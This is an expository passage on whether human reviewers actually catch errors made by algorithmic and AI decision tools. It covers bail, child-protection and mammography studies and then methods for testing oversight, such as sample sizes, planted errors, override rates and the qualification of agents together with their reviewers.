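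None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Only 24 results came from experiments with both feedback and explanations.

These figures also measure total performance, not error detection. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned over time to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who learns to stop overruling it will score higher but correct fewer of its errors.

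In the coding experiment, participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. The share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The rate of extra checking stayed at about 92%, but they recognised the error in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their checks seem to have become better targeted, which suggests greater sensitivity to errors and not just more suspicion.

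However, every participant saw their results, so practice alone might explain the improvement. One participant suspected after the first round that there was "a trap in the questions", and learning to expect traps in an experiment may not carry over to office work. Average confidence on tasks with a hidden error barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

Any extra vigilance may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it fits a familiar pattern in which people relax once a system seems to be working again.

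Feedback is easiest to provide when people soon learn the right answer in every case. A programmer can run a better test within minutes. But a benefits office that refuses a genuine claim may never learn of its mistake, so its staff would get feedback mainly on the claims they approved.

### Sending people only some of the cases

An agency could also let the algorithm decide most cases and send people only those where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the benefits office can identify 200 of its 1,000 cases that contain 60 of the tool's 100 errors. The officer reviews only those 200 and, as before, rejects 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. She fixes 18 errors and spoils 7 right answers, which brings joint accuracy to 91.1%, compared with 88.5% when she reviewed every case. Accuracy is higher because she has fewer right answers to spoil, even though she is no better at recognising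 errors.

The benefit depends on sending the officer the right cases. If the office chose the 200 at random, they would contain about 20 errors. The officer would correct 6 of these but change 9 correct results to wrong ones, so accuracy would be 89.7%, slightly below the tool's own 90%. In experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, the AI's confidence did not predict its errors well enough for this kind of rule to help much. Cases that are difficult for a tool may also be difficult for people, and the officer would then catch fewer than 30% of the errors in them.

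Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment to study when to automate a decision and when to give a person the AI's prediction. People underused the predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. This is another reason to consider routing, since human review may add little when the AI is confident and the agency could use the time elsewhere.

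But an AI can be confident and wrong. People are likely to review cases less carefully when the AI is confident, and if the agency automates those cases, nobody reviews them. In the benefits example, automation would keep 40 of the tool's 100 errors from reaching the officer. Joint accuracy would be higher than when she reviewed every case, but she would correct 18 errors instead of 30.

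## What happens when courts, welfare agencies and hospitals use such tools?

In most experiments so far, researchers knew the right answer to every question and could check people's decisions against it. Courts and agencies usually can't, because the decision affects what anyone later finds out. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers studying bail hearings, child protection and breast cancer screening have dealt with these missing answers in different ways.

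### A bail judge with and without a score

The Dane County trial covered 1,891 first arrests and randomly assigned whether the judge saw the PSA's risk scores. The same judge decided cases with and without the scores, so differences in harshness between judges do not affect the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at three kinds of misconduct. Of the people arrested, 18% missed a court date, 25% committed a new crime and 5% committed a new violent crime.

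The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers see only the first kind of error, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes become visible. This is called the selective labels problem. Comparing misconduct only among people with signature bonds would be misleading, since a judge who gave them only to the ten safest people would have a nearly perfect record.

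Random assignment can get around this. With enough cases, the hearings with and without the score should include about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If more of these people get a signature bond when the judge has the score, fewer must be getting cash bail. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 hearings of each kind.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
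| Signature bond, and the person behaved | 560 | 590 |
| Signature bond, and the person misbehaved | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail, but the person would have behaved | Unknown | 30 fewer than without |
| Cash bail, and the person would have misbehaved | Unknown | 10 more than without |

The score has prevented 10 mistaken signature bonds and 30 unnecessary cash bail decisions, so the judge makes 40 fewer errors. Nobody needs to know how many errors she made in total. If an unnecessary cash bail decision is ℓ times as bad as a mistaken signature bond, the general formula is:

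change in harm = change in signature bonds followed by misconduct − ℓ × change in signature bonds followed by good behaviour

With ℓ = 1, this gives −10 − 30, or −40. With ℓ = 0.5, it gives −25.

In the real trial, the score made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. Seeing the score made the judge agree with the recommendation slightly more often, but she showed no sign of getting better at choosing which recommendations to override.

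A finding of no average effect can hide changes in opposite directions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found little overall effect on decisions. But it found tentative evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

### Replacing the judge

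The researchers also compared the judge's decisions with those of the PSA's formula. When the two agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagreed.

In the 943 hearings without the score, the judge and the formula disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the formula recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the researchers could see how the person behaved. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the formula would not have, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond.

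Suppose 10% of the 195 people misbehaved. The formula would have been right about roughly 20 of them and wrong about 175, making 155 more errors than the judge. In the best case for the formula, all 89 of the others would have behaved and the judge would have been wrong about every one of them, but the formula would still have made 66 more errors overall. If 30% of the 195 had misbehaved, however, the judge's advantage would be only about 77 errors, and the 89 unknown cases could reverse it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst cases in a similar way, and use the hearings with the score to narrow the range between them.

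They found that the formula alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did, especially on non-white people. It would also have made more errors overall in predicting new violent crime. The overall comparison was less certain for missed court dates and new crimes of any kind.

Someone who cares much more about preventing misconduct than about avoiding unnecessary bail might still prefer the formula. The researchers therefore varied ℓ, which measures how bad an unnecessary cash bail decision is relative to a mistaken signature bond, from 0.01 to 100. For violent crime, the judge alone was better whenever ℓ was at least 0.35. For missed court dates, ℓ had to be at least 1.63. Below those values the data were inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any value.

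The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and had it choose between cash bail and a signature bond. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Current models are much stronger, but a better model given the same few facts would still lack whatever else the judge learned at the hearing.

These results come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and from one judge. They also depend on a narrow definition of a correct decision. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if the person pays it, goes free and commits the same crime anyway.

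### When other judges override

The Dane County judge may not be typical. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in an American city and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most would have done about as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

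Selective labels are a problem here too, and the scores were not randomly assigned. The study is one of a group that, as Ben-Michael and colleagues explain, use the near-random assignment of cases to judges with different release rates. If a lenient judge and a strict judge get similar defendants, the people whom only the lenient judge releases give some idea of how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

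The two findings are compatible. The Dane County judge may resemble the better 10%, or the PSA may be a weaker tool than the city's algorithm. The studies also measure different things, since one compares a judge's decisions across a whole caseload with a formula's and the other concentrates on overrides. For an agency, the variation between judges may matter more than either average. A court that gives every judge the same freedom to override will get good corrections from a few and mostly noise from the rest, and it can't tell which judges are which without checking how their decisions turned out.

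Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article on the research, adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. One possible reason is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime.

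Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal. The change made little difference to misconduct by defendants, but a court that evaluated use of the algorithm by how often judges agreed with it would have recorded an improvement.

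People may also disagree with a tool because they have a different aim. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied the use of risk scores at sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores. That leniency is a mistake if the only aim is to predict reoffending, but courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame, which a risk score doesn't measure.

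### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Staff can't investigate them all. An unnecessary investigation burdens a family, but a child in danger may die if staff miss the case.

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The tool converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child on the call. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

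A software fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. The live system wrongly read some parts of families' records as zero, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the actions they had taken on 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

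Staff were good at avoiding the consequences of scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the others. When a family should have triggered the rule requiring a supervisor's approval but had a displayed removal score more than 12 points too low, staff were still about as likely to investigate as when a family's score had correctly triggered the rule.

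Staff did less well when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close. Of the calls flagged by mistake, they investigated 57% and made the extra effort to reject the rest. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that staff recognised overestimates.

The recalculated score is only a better prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. The results of the investigations provide some further support. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But this evidence has its own selective labels problem, because investigators visited only the families that staff had selected.

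Staff had heard the call and could look up the correct family history in the county's database, two important sources of information that the faulty score lacked. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had earlier raised the same worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand.

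Staff may never have noticed that any score was wrong. They could have decided mainly from the call and the records, with the score as one consideration among several. They did not ignore the tool, though. After the launch, they still investigated about 45% of calls overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for calls whose recalculated removal score was at least 18. Whether a worker spotted a wrong score or relied on better information matters little for the child, but it matters more for the agency because workers who never notice the fault won't report it.

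### A field trial in Colorado

The Allegheny study shows how staff responded to wrong scores but not whether the tool made children safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a similar tool did so in a large Colorado county. Their randomised trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decide which families to investigate. They have only minutes for each report. The researchers randomly assigned families to two groups, one with a score available to the team and one without, and each family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Teams did not have to use it, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where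 it was available.

Grimon and Mills avoided much of the selective labels problem by using statewide hospital records, which showed injuries whether or not anyone had investigated the family. Their index of harm combined six measures, including urgent admissions, injuries and visits related to drugs or alcohol.

Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who later entered foster care had scored 0.46 higher on the index than other children. Hospital visits for injuries were 21% lower with the score, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 without it, though this result was less certain (p = 0.068). About 1.5% of children in the group without the score were in the worst 1% of the index, compared with 0.6% in the group with it.

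These benefits are large for a tool that only displays a score, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The researchers specified the six measures before the trial but not the index that combined them. All six moved in the right direction, but none was statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level, and the comparison of the worst 1% was not in the original plan. The tool also had no clear effect on new reports to the agency or on removals from home. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, the tool was temporarily unavailable, and their outcomes were like those of the group without it, which supports the main result.

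Teams achieved this by choosing differently among families with similar scores, not by investigating more families or more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than uninvestigated children in the other group, although this difference also narrowly missed the 5% threshold. Among the children they did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from about 6% to 11%.

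The score helped even though teams did not simply follow it, probably because they had information the model lacked. The model used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with the agency, but nothing about the new allegation, which teams had just heard read aloud. Teams also knew the legal rules and could consider whether another visit would help, which is different from whether a child is at high risk. A family that investigators visited last month may have a very high score and gain little from a second visit. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child has no history and a low score.

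The teams could already look up nearly everything in the score. Grimon and Mills think that summarising the history gave the teams more time to consider how the new allegation fitted with it. Notes from meetings with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention family structure, and the same was true of words about timing and change, such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. These findings fit their explanation, but a simple reminder to think about family history might have had some of the same effect.

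The trial also offers tentative evidence on race. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without access to the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black. Teams with access investigated Black children at about the same rate as others. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

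### Would the Colorado score have done better alone?

The law did not allow the researchers to select children by score alone, so they estimated what would have happened if the 30% with the highest risk scores had been selected. They used the children's actual outcomes where this selection would have matched the choices of teams working without the score, and made assumptions where it would not.

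For children whom the teams investigated but the score would not have selected, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. This favours the score, since an investigation might have protected some of those children. For children whom only the score would have selected, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

Even with the generous assumption, teams with the score did slightly better than the score alone when the assumed benefits were realistic, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together outperformed either one alone. The case for synergy is weaker than the case for augmentation, because the improvement over people alone comes from a randomised comparison, whereas the improvement over the algorithm comes from a simulation that showed no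 clear difference in harm between the teams and the algorithm.

They also asked whether teams should have followed the score more closely, for instance under a rule like Allegheny's. Among uninvestigated children with the top score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could. A rule requiring more investigations would probably have helped teams that could not see the score, but it would have helped much less when teams had the score and could use their own judgment.

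### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden compared this with AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one procedure or the other. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) published its main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They examined cancers that screening had missed, called interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting these cancers lets researchers find errors among women who were told their scan was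 clear.

HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The researchers had set out to test whether AI support was worse than standard reading by more than a small margin, and they found that it was not. Some coverage went further, with ecancer reporting that AI support reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The two rates do differ by 12%, but with about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

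The evidence is clearer that AI support found more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here means the share of cancers caught at screening, out of those and the interval cancers that appeared later. It was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, epocrates reports. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier results showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

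Sensitivity can rise without a matching fall in missed cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers with AI support than without (340 versus 260), but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have come to light only after the follow-up ended, so finding them early could still help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers in the AI group were less often invasive or large, which is encouraging, but longer follow-up would provide more evidence about the benefit to patients.

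The trial tested the whole reading procedure, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The AI's marks may have helped radiologists notice cancers, or the risk scores may have directed a second reader to the right scans. The trial also didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI. If the AI gave a scan with cancer a low risk score and no marks, only one radiologist would read it, and nothing would prompt a closer look. The interval cancer rate includes any cancers missed this way, but doesn't separate them from those that two unaided radiologists would also have missed.

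A hospital that wants the same results should therefore copy the procedure as well as the software. If the hospital used the AI only to mark suspicious areas, or let the AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist, it would be relying on a procedure the trial did not test.

### Why the results differ

| | What people knew that the tool did not | Who did what | Outcome measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
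| Dane County | Anything at the hearing beyond the formula's inputs | A judge decided, with or without the score | Missed court dates and new crimes | Judge alone, with best and worst cases for the formula alone |
| Allegheny County | The call and the correct records | Staff decided, but needed approval to close high-scoring calls | Response to wrong scores, and services after an investigation | The same staff when the score was right |
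| Colorado | The new allegation and the family's current situation | A team decided, usually after seeing the score | Hospital visits | Teams alone, with an estimate for the score alone |
| MASAI | Not measured | The AI set the number of readers and marked scans, and radiologists read them | Cancers found at screening and afterwards | Two radiologists without AI |

Extra information can't fully explain Colorado's success, because the Dane County judge also had some. The tools may have differed in how much work they saved. The PSA summarises nine factors that a judge can probably take in quickly from the file, so the score may have added little to what she had already considered. The Colorado score condensed hundreds of facts that a team would have struggled to gather in a few minutes. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another trial of the PSA, in which the researchers could see all the information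 that judges had when they decided. Such data should make it easier to work out what judges add.

The Colorado teams also knew what was missing from their score. Its designers had deliberately excluded current concerns so that social workers would assess them, and the teams were trained not to decide from the score alone. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving an algorithm more data could make it a less useful adviser if people no longer know what they can contribute. This remains a hypothesis because nobody tested a broader score in the same county.

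Group discussion may have helped as well. Each Colorado team had to reach a unanimous decision, so a worker who wanted to follow or ignore the score had to persuade colleagues, whereas the Dane County judge decided alone. Larger teams in Colorado reduced some disparities more than smaller ones, but the agency did not assign workers to teams at random.

The outcome researchers choose to measure also affects what they can find. Grimon and Mills would have found no clear benefit if they had counted only new reports to the agency. If the Swedish researchers had counted only the cancers found at screening, the benefit would have looked much larger than it does when measured by interval cancers.

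None of these organisations let an algorithm decide alone during the evaluation, so the comparisons with full automation are all calculated. Only the Allegheny study looked directly at what staff did when the tool was wrong, which it could do because of a software fault. The Colorado agency has good evidence that its tool helped its teams protect children. If it also told families that social workers catch the score's mistakes, its evidence would come from a study of different staff in Pennsylvania.

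## What evidence would show that oversight works?

An agency that wants to know how its staff will respond to wrong outputs has to test them before it adopts a tool, rather than wait for a software fault like the one in Allegheny County. In the test, staff see some outputs that the testers know to be wrong, mixed with many that are right.

### From the laboratory to the office

Green proposes testing in stages. Developers first run experiments with lay people, in a laboratory or on a platform such as Mechanical Turk, to find out where people go wrong with the tool and to try remedies. These experiments are quick, and nobody's benefits or liberty depend on them. Developers and the government then test the most promising remedies on practitioners, still in a laboratory, to estimate what would happen in real use. The agency adopts the tool only if these tests suggest that it will improve decisions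 and that staff can do the oversight expected of them. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring staff afterwards, for example by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities.

Green accepts that an agency could start by testing practitioners. He prefers to begin with lay people because researchers can recruit more of them and try more designs, and he expects testing lay people to matter less as knowledge improves. Lay people are probably more useful for finding faults in a design than for predicting how many errors officials will catch. In the coding experiment, for example, a test on beginners alone would have badly underestimated the advanced programmers.

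Participants in Green's laboratory tests know that no real family or defendant will suffer if they are wrong. His monitoring covers real decisions, but without a comparison group the agency can't tell whether decisions improved because of the tool or for some other reason. A randomised field trial like the one in Colorado would cover real decisions and include a comparison group. An agency that plans to introduce a tool gradually could randomly choose which offices get it first and compare them with the offices still waiting.

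### A test for one tool

Suppose the benefits office wants to test its fraud tool, which is right on 90% of claims. It needs claims with known answers, so it takes a random sample of closed claims and asks experienced investigators to determine whether each was fraudulent, without seeing the tool's output. The sample has to include claims that nobody appealed or investigated at the time, because otherwise the selective labels problem would carry over into the test.

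The test compares officers alone, the tool alone, and officers with the tool. The office can test the tool alone without participants by scoring its outputs on the same claims. For the other two arms, one group of officers decides some claims with the tool and the rest without it, and a second group does the reverse. Every claim then gets decided both ways, and no officer sees the same claim twice. Because each officer works in both arms, a few unusually good officers can't skew the comparison.

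| What to report | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Retention rate | How often do officers keep the tool's right answers? |
| Correction rate | How often do they fix its wrong ones? |
| Joint accuracy, beside the accuracy of officers alone and the tool alone | Does the tool improve decisions, and do officers improve on the tool? |
| All of these for each group of claimants | Do officers catch errors for some people and miss them for others? |
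| Minutes per claim | Could officers work like this with a normal caseload? |

Evaluations of oversight should report time and accuracy separately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a checklist interface that helped people find errors faster but did not make their judgments meaningfully more accurate. A combined "efficiency" score would have hidden that difference.

Officers' own views of their work are a poor substitute for these measures. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: perceived (how well people think they have checked), behavioural (the checking they do) and effective (whether they deal with the error). Their participants often scored well on the first two but still missed the error.

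The office should also choose its pass marks before it sees any results, because afterwards it can nearly always find a standard that it has met. If it intends to tell claimants that officers catch at least 40% of the tool's mistakes, the test should support that figure even after allowing for chance.

### How many cases the test needs

The number of wrong outputs usually limits the test more than the total number of cases. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs about:

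n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

If the correction rate is near 50% and the office wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, the sample size n is about 96. All 96 outputs must be wrong, because officers can't correct a right one. The fraud tool errs in 10% of claims, so about 960 ordinary claims should contain enough errors. Testing oversight of a more accurate tool would take more ordinary cases, about 1,920 at a 5% error rate and about 4,800 at 2%.

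The table gives approximate numbers for the fraud tool. The last two rows assume that the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the office wants to know | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Correction rate, to within 10 points | 96 wrong outputs, or 960 ordinary claims |
| Correction rate, to within 5 points | 384 wrong outputs, or 3,840 ordinary claims |
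| Correction rate for a group that files a fifth of all claims, to within 10 points | 96 wrong outputs in that group, or 4,800 ordinary claims |
| Whether officers with the tool (88% right) do better than officers alone (80%) | 330 decisions in each arm |
| Whether one review procedure (90% right) is better than another (88%) | 3,800 decisions in each arm |

A modest pilot can therefore show that the tool helps while providing little evidence about oversight. With 330 claims, the tool would produce about 33 wrong outputs, so the office could estimate a correction rate near 50% only to within 17 percentage points.

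Comparing officers' final decisions with the tool's answers takes fewer claims than comparing two review procedures on separate sets of claims. The officers and the tool assess the same claims, so their accuracy can differ only where an officer overrides the tool. If officers correct the tool's errors on 3% of claims and introduce errors on 5%, about 1,600 claims would be enough to detect the 2-point loss in accuracy.

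These figures assume that every decision is independent, but one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, because a careless officer is careless on many claims. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's results are, from 0 to 1. Even if ρ is only 0.02, the multiplier is nearly 3 when each officer decides 100 claims, so the 3,800 decisions become about 11,300, from 113 officers instead of 38. If each officer decides 20 claims, the total falls to about 5,200 decisions, but the office needs about 260 officers, more than most agencies can spare. Testing each officer under both procedures reduces the problem, because much of the difference between officers then cancels out.

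Errors can also resemble each other. An office that showed the same four wrong outputs to 24 officers would get 96 responses but learn about only four errors. Success in the coding experiment varied so much from task to task that the choice of those four errors could decide the result.

### Planting errors

Some mistakes are too rare to wait for. If the fraud tool attaches the wrong person's file once in 1,000 claims, the office would need about 96,000 ordinary claims to see 96 examples. It can instead alter correct outputs and check whether officers notice the mistakes.

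Airports already test baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or other banned item to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns immediately whether she caught it. Many airports use the results to measure how well screeners detect threats, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. The feedback is also useful because a screener would otherwise rarely learn that she had missed something.

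In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest the same for people who oversee AI agents. They call the planted errors "canaries" and propose that when someone misses them, the organisation should give that person a break, a change of task or retraining.

The main weakness of planted errors is that people search differently when errors are common. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare. A test in which half the outputs are wrong needs only 192 claims, but officers will soon notice the unusual number of errors and object more readily.

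Suspicion alone can make a test result look much better. If the test led the benefits officer to reject 20% of right outputs instead of her usual 5%, she would also reject about 61% of wrong ones instead of 30%, without becoming any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The office would then report a correction rate about twice the rate in real claims.

A safer design hides planted errors in ordinary work at a low rate. If one claim in 50 has a planted error, the share of wrong outputs that officers see rises from 10% to about 12%, which they are unlikely to notice. It takes 4,800 claims to plant 96 errors this way, but officers would have decided nearly all of those claims anyway. The office needs a reliable way to remove each planted error before it affects a real claimant. If the office stops planting errors after the test, the result may no longer apply, because officers will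 have lost the feedback and the reason to stay alert.

Planted errors must also resemble real ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find, and accounting for the difficulty of each image. An office can build such a library from known mistakes, but it can't plant a kind of error that nobody has discovered yet. A good result therefore doesn't show how staff would respond to a new fault.

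The same study strongly recommends combining data over many images before judging an individual screener. An officer who sees two planted errors a month would take four years to see 96. Missing both in one month is weak evidence that she is bad at her job, and an office that disciplines people on such evidence will mostly punish officers who were unlucky.

### What an override rate can hide

Offices often have an override rate already, because their software records it. But a rate of, for example, 10% does not prove that staff think for themselves.

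Suppose a tool gets 900 of 1,000 claims right and officers override it in 100. The log would show 100 overrides whichever claims they chose, but joint accuracy depends on the choice. If they override exactly the 100 that the tool got wrong, joint accuracy is 100%. If they pick at random, they will on average fix 10 errors and spoil 90 right answers, so joint accuracy is 82%, below the 90% they would get by never overriding.

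Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching whether disagreement falls as staff tire, and whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Either pattern is a good reason to investigate, but officers may also disagree less because an update improved the tool or because they have learned which outputs to trust. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. For example, officers who know that managers want to see overrides can easily override some outputs just to satisfy them.

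The log becomes useful if the office rechecks a random sample of claims, including those where the officer agreed with the tool. In 1,000 claims, the benefits officer overrides the tool 75 times and is right in 30 of those cases. Rechecking only the overrides would reveal her 45 mistaken ones but none of the 70 errors she approved. A random sample of 100 of her 925 approvals should contain about eight of these errors.

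### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

Many organisations now want an AI agent to handle most cases alone and people to review the rest. Testing the agent by itself can't show whether this will work, because the result also depends on which cases reach a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI company Scale AI, propose a way to test the whole arrangement.

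Their example is a clinical audit. An agent searches a patient's records to answer a question such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives one of four verdicts, two of which mean that the answer is uncertain, and states how confident it is. The organisation accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a clinician. Its reliability is then:

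reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

The researchers ran 16 agents on 750 cases. For each agent, they used half the cases to find the highest share of verdicts that the organisation could accept while staying 5 points above its target. They then fixed the resulting threshold and tested it on the other half. For an agent to qualify at a target of 76%, the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability had to be at least 76%. GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases going to review, but it failed because the lower end was 72.5%.

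Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. The third row of the table follows from the published figures.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, on the first half of the cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
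| Lowest success rate of review at which it would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors, so the organisation could accept more of its verdicts and still have fewer errors overall. The researchers chose this pair before looking at the second half of the cases, which makes a lucky pick less likely.

The size of the gap is less certain. Some agents use only a few different confidence levels, so a small change in the threshold can send many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 in 33.9%, even though the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. The nearest threshold available for Qwen went well past the target, to 87.4%. Chatrath and colleagues call the amount of review at a single target "a noisy summary" and prefer to compare agents across a range of targets.

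A bigger limitation is that no clinician reviewed any cases. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right verdict, which is demanding because the cases sent for review are the ones where the agent did worst. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, it was right in only about 46% of those sent for review. Even if clinicians never changed a right verdict to a wrong one, they would have to correct about 82% of the wrong verdicts to reach 90%. The correction rate was below 60% in the heart-sound trial, in the coding experiment and among people helped by Gemini. Clinicians who redid each audit from the start might do much better, but someone would have to test this.

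The last row of the table is therefore the most useful to a buyer, because it turns the assumption into a requirement that the buyer can check with its own staff. If the buyer's clinicians get 75% of reviewed cases right, Sonnet 5 still qualifies under this policy, but GPT-5.4 does not.

READY also shows why an agency should ask how a system met the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro also met it, but only because the policy sent all its cases to a person.

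### Checklists or experiments

Experiments are expensive, so an auditor may prefer a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two. Its sample checklist covers whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button.

An office could tick all three items while its staff catch no errors. Green points out that automation bias can persist after training, and a stop button is useful only if staff know when to press it. Langer and colleagues describe an experiment that tests whether overseers monitoring a system for a set period detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

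They also explain why organisations might avoid such experiments. Designing them takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, which many small businesses lack. One experiment may not be enough, and results for one kind of work may not apply to another. A driver supervising an autonomous vehicle has to stay alert for hours, whereas someone reviewing credit decisions may need to reason about fairness. Experimenters also can't count unfair outputs until somebody chooses a definition of fairness.

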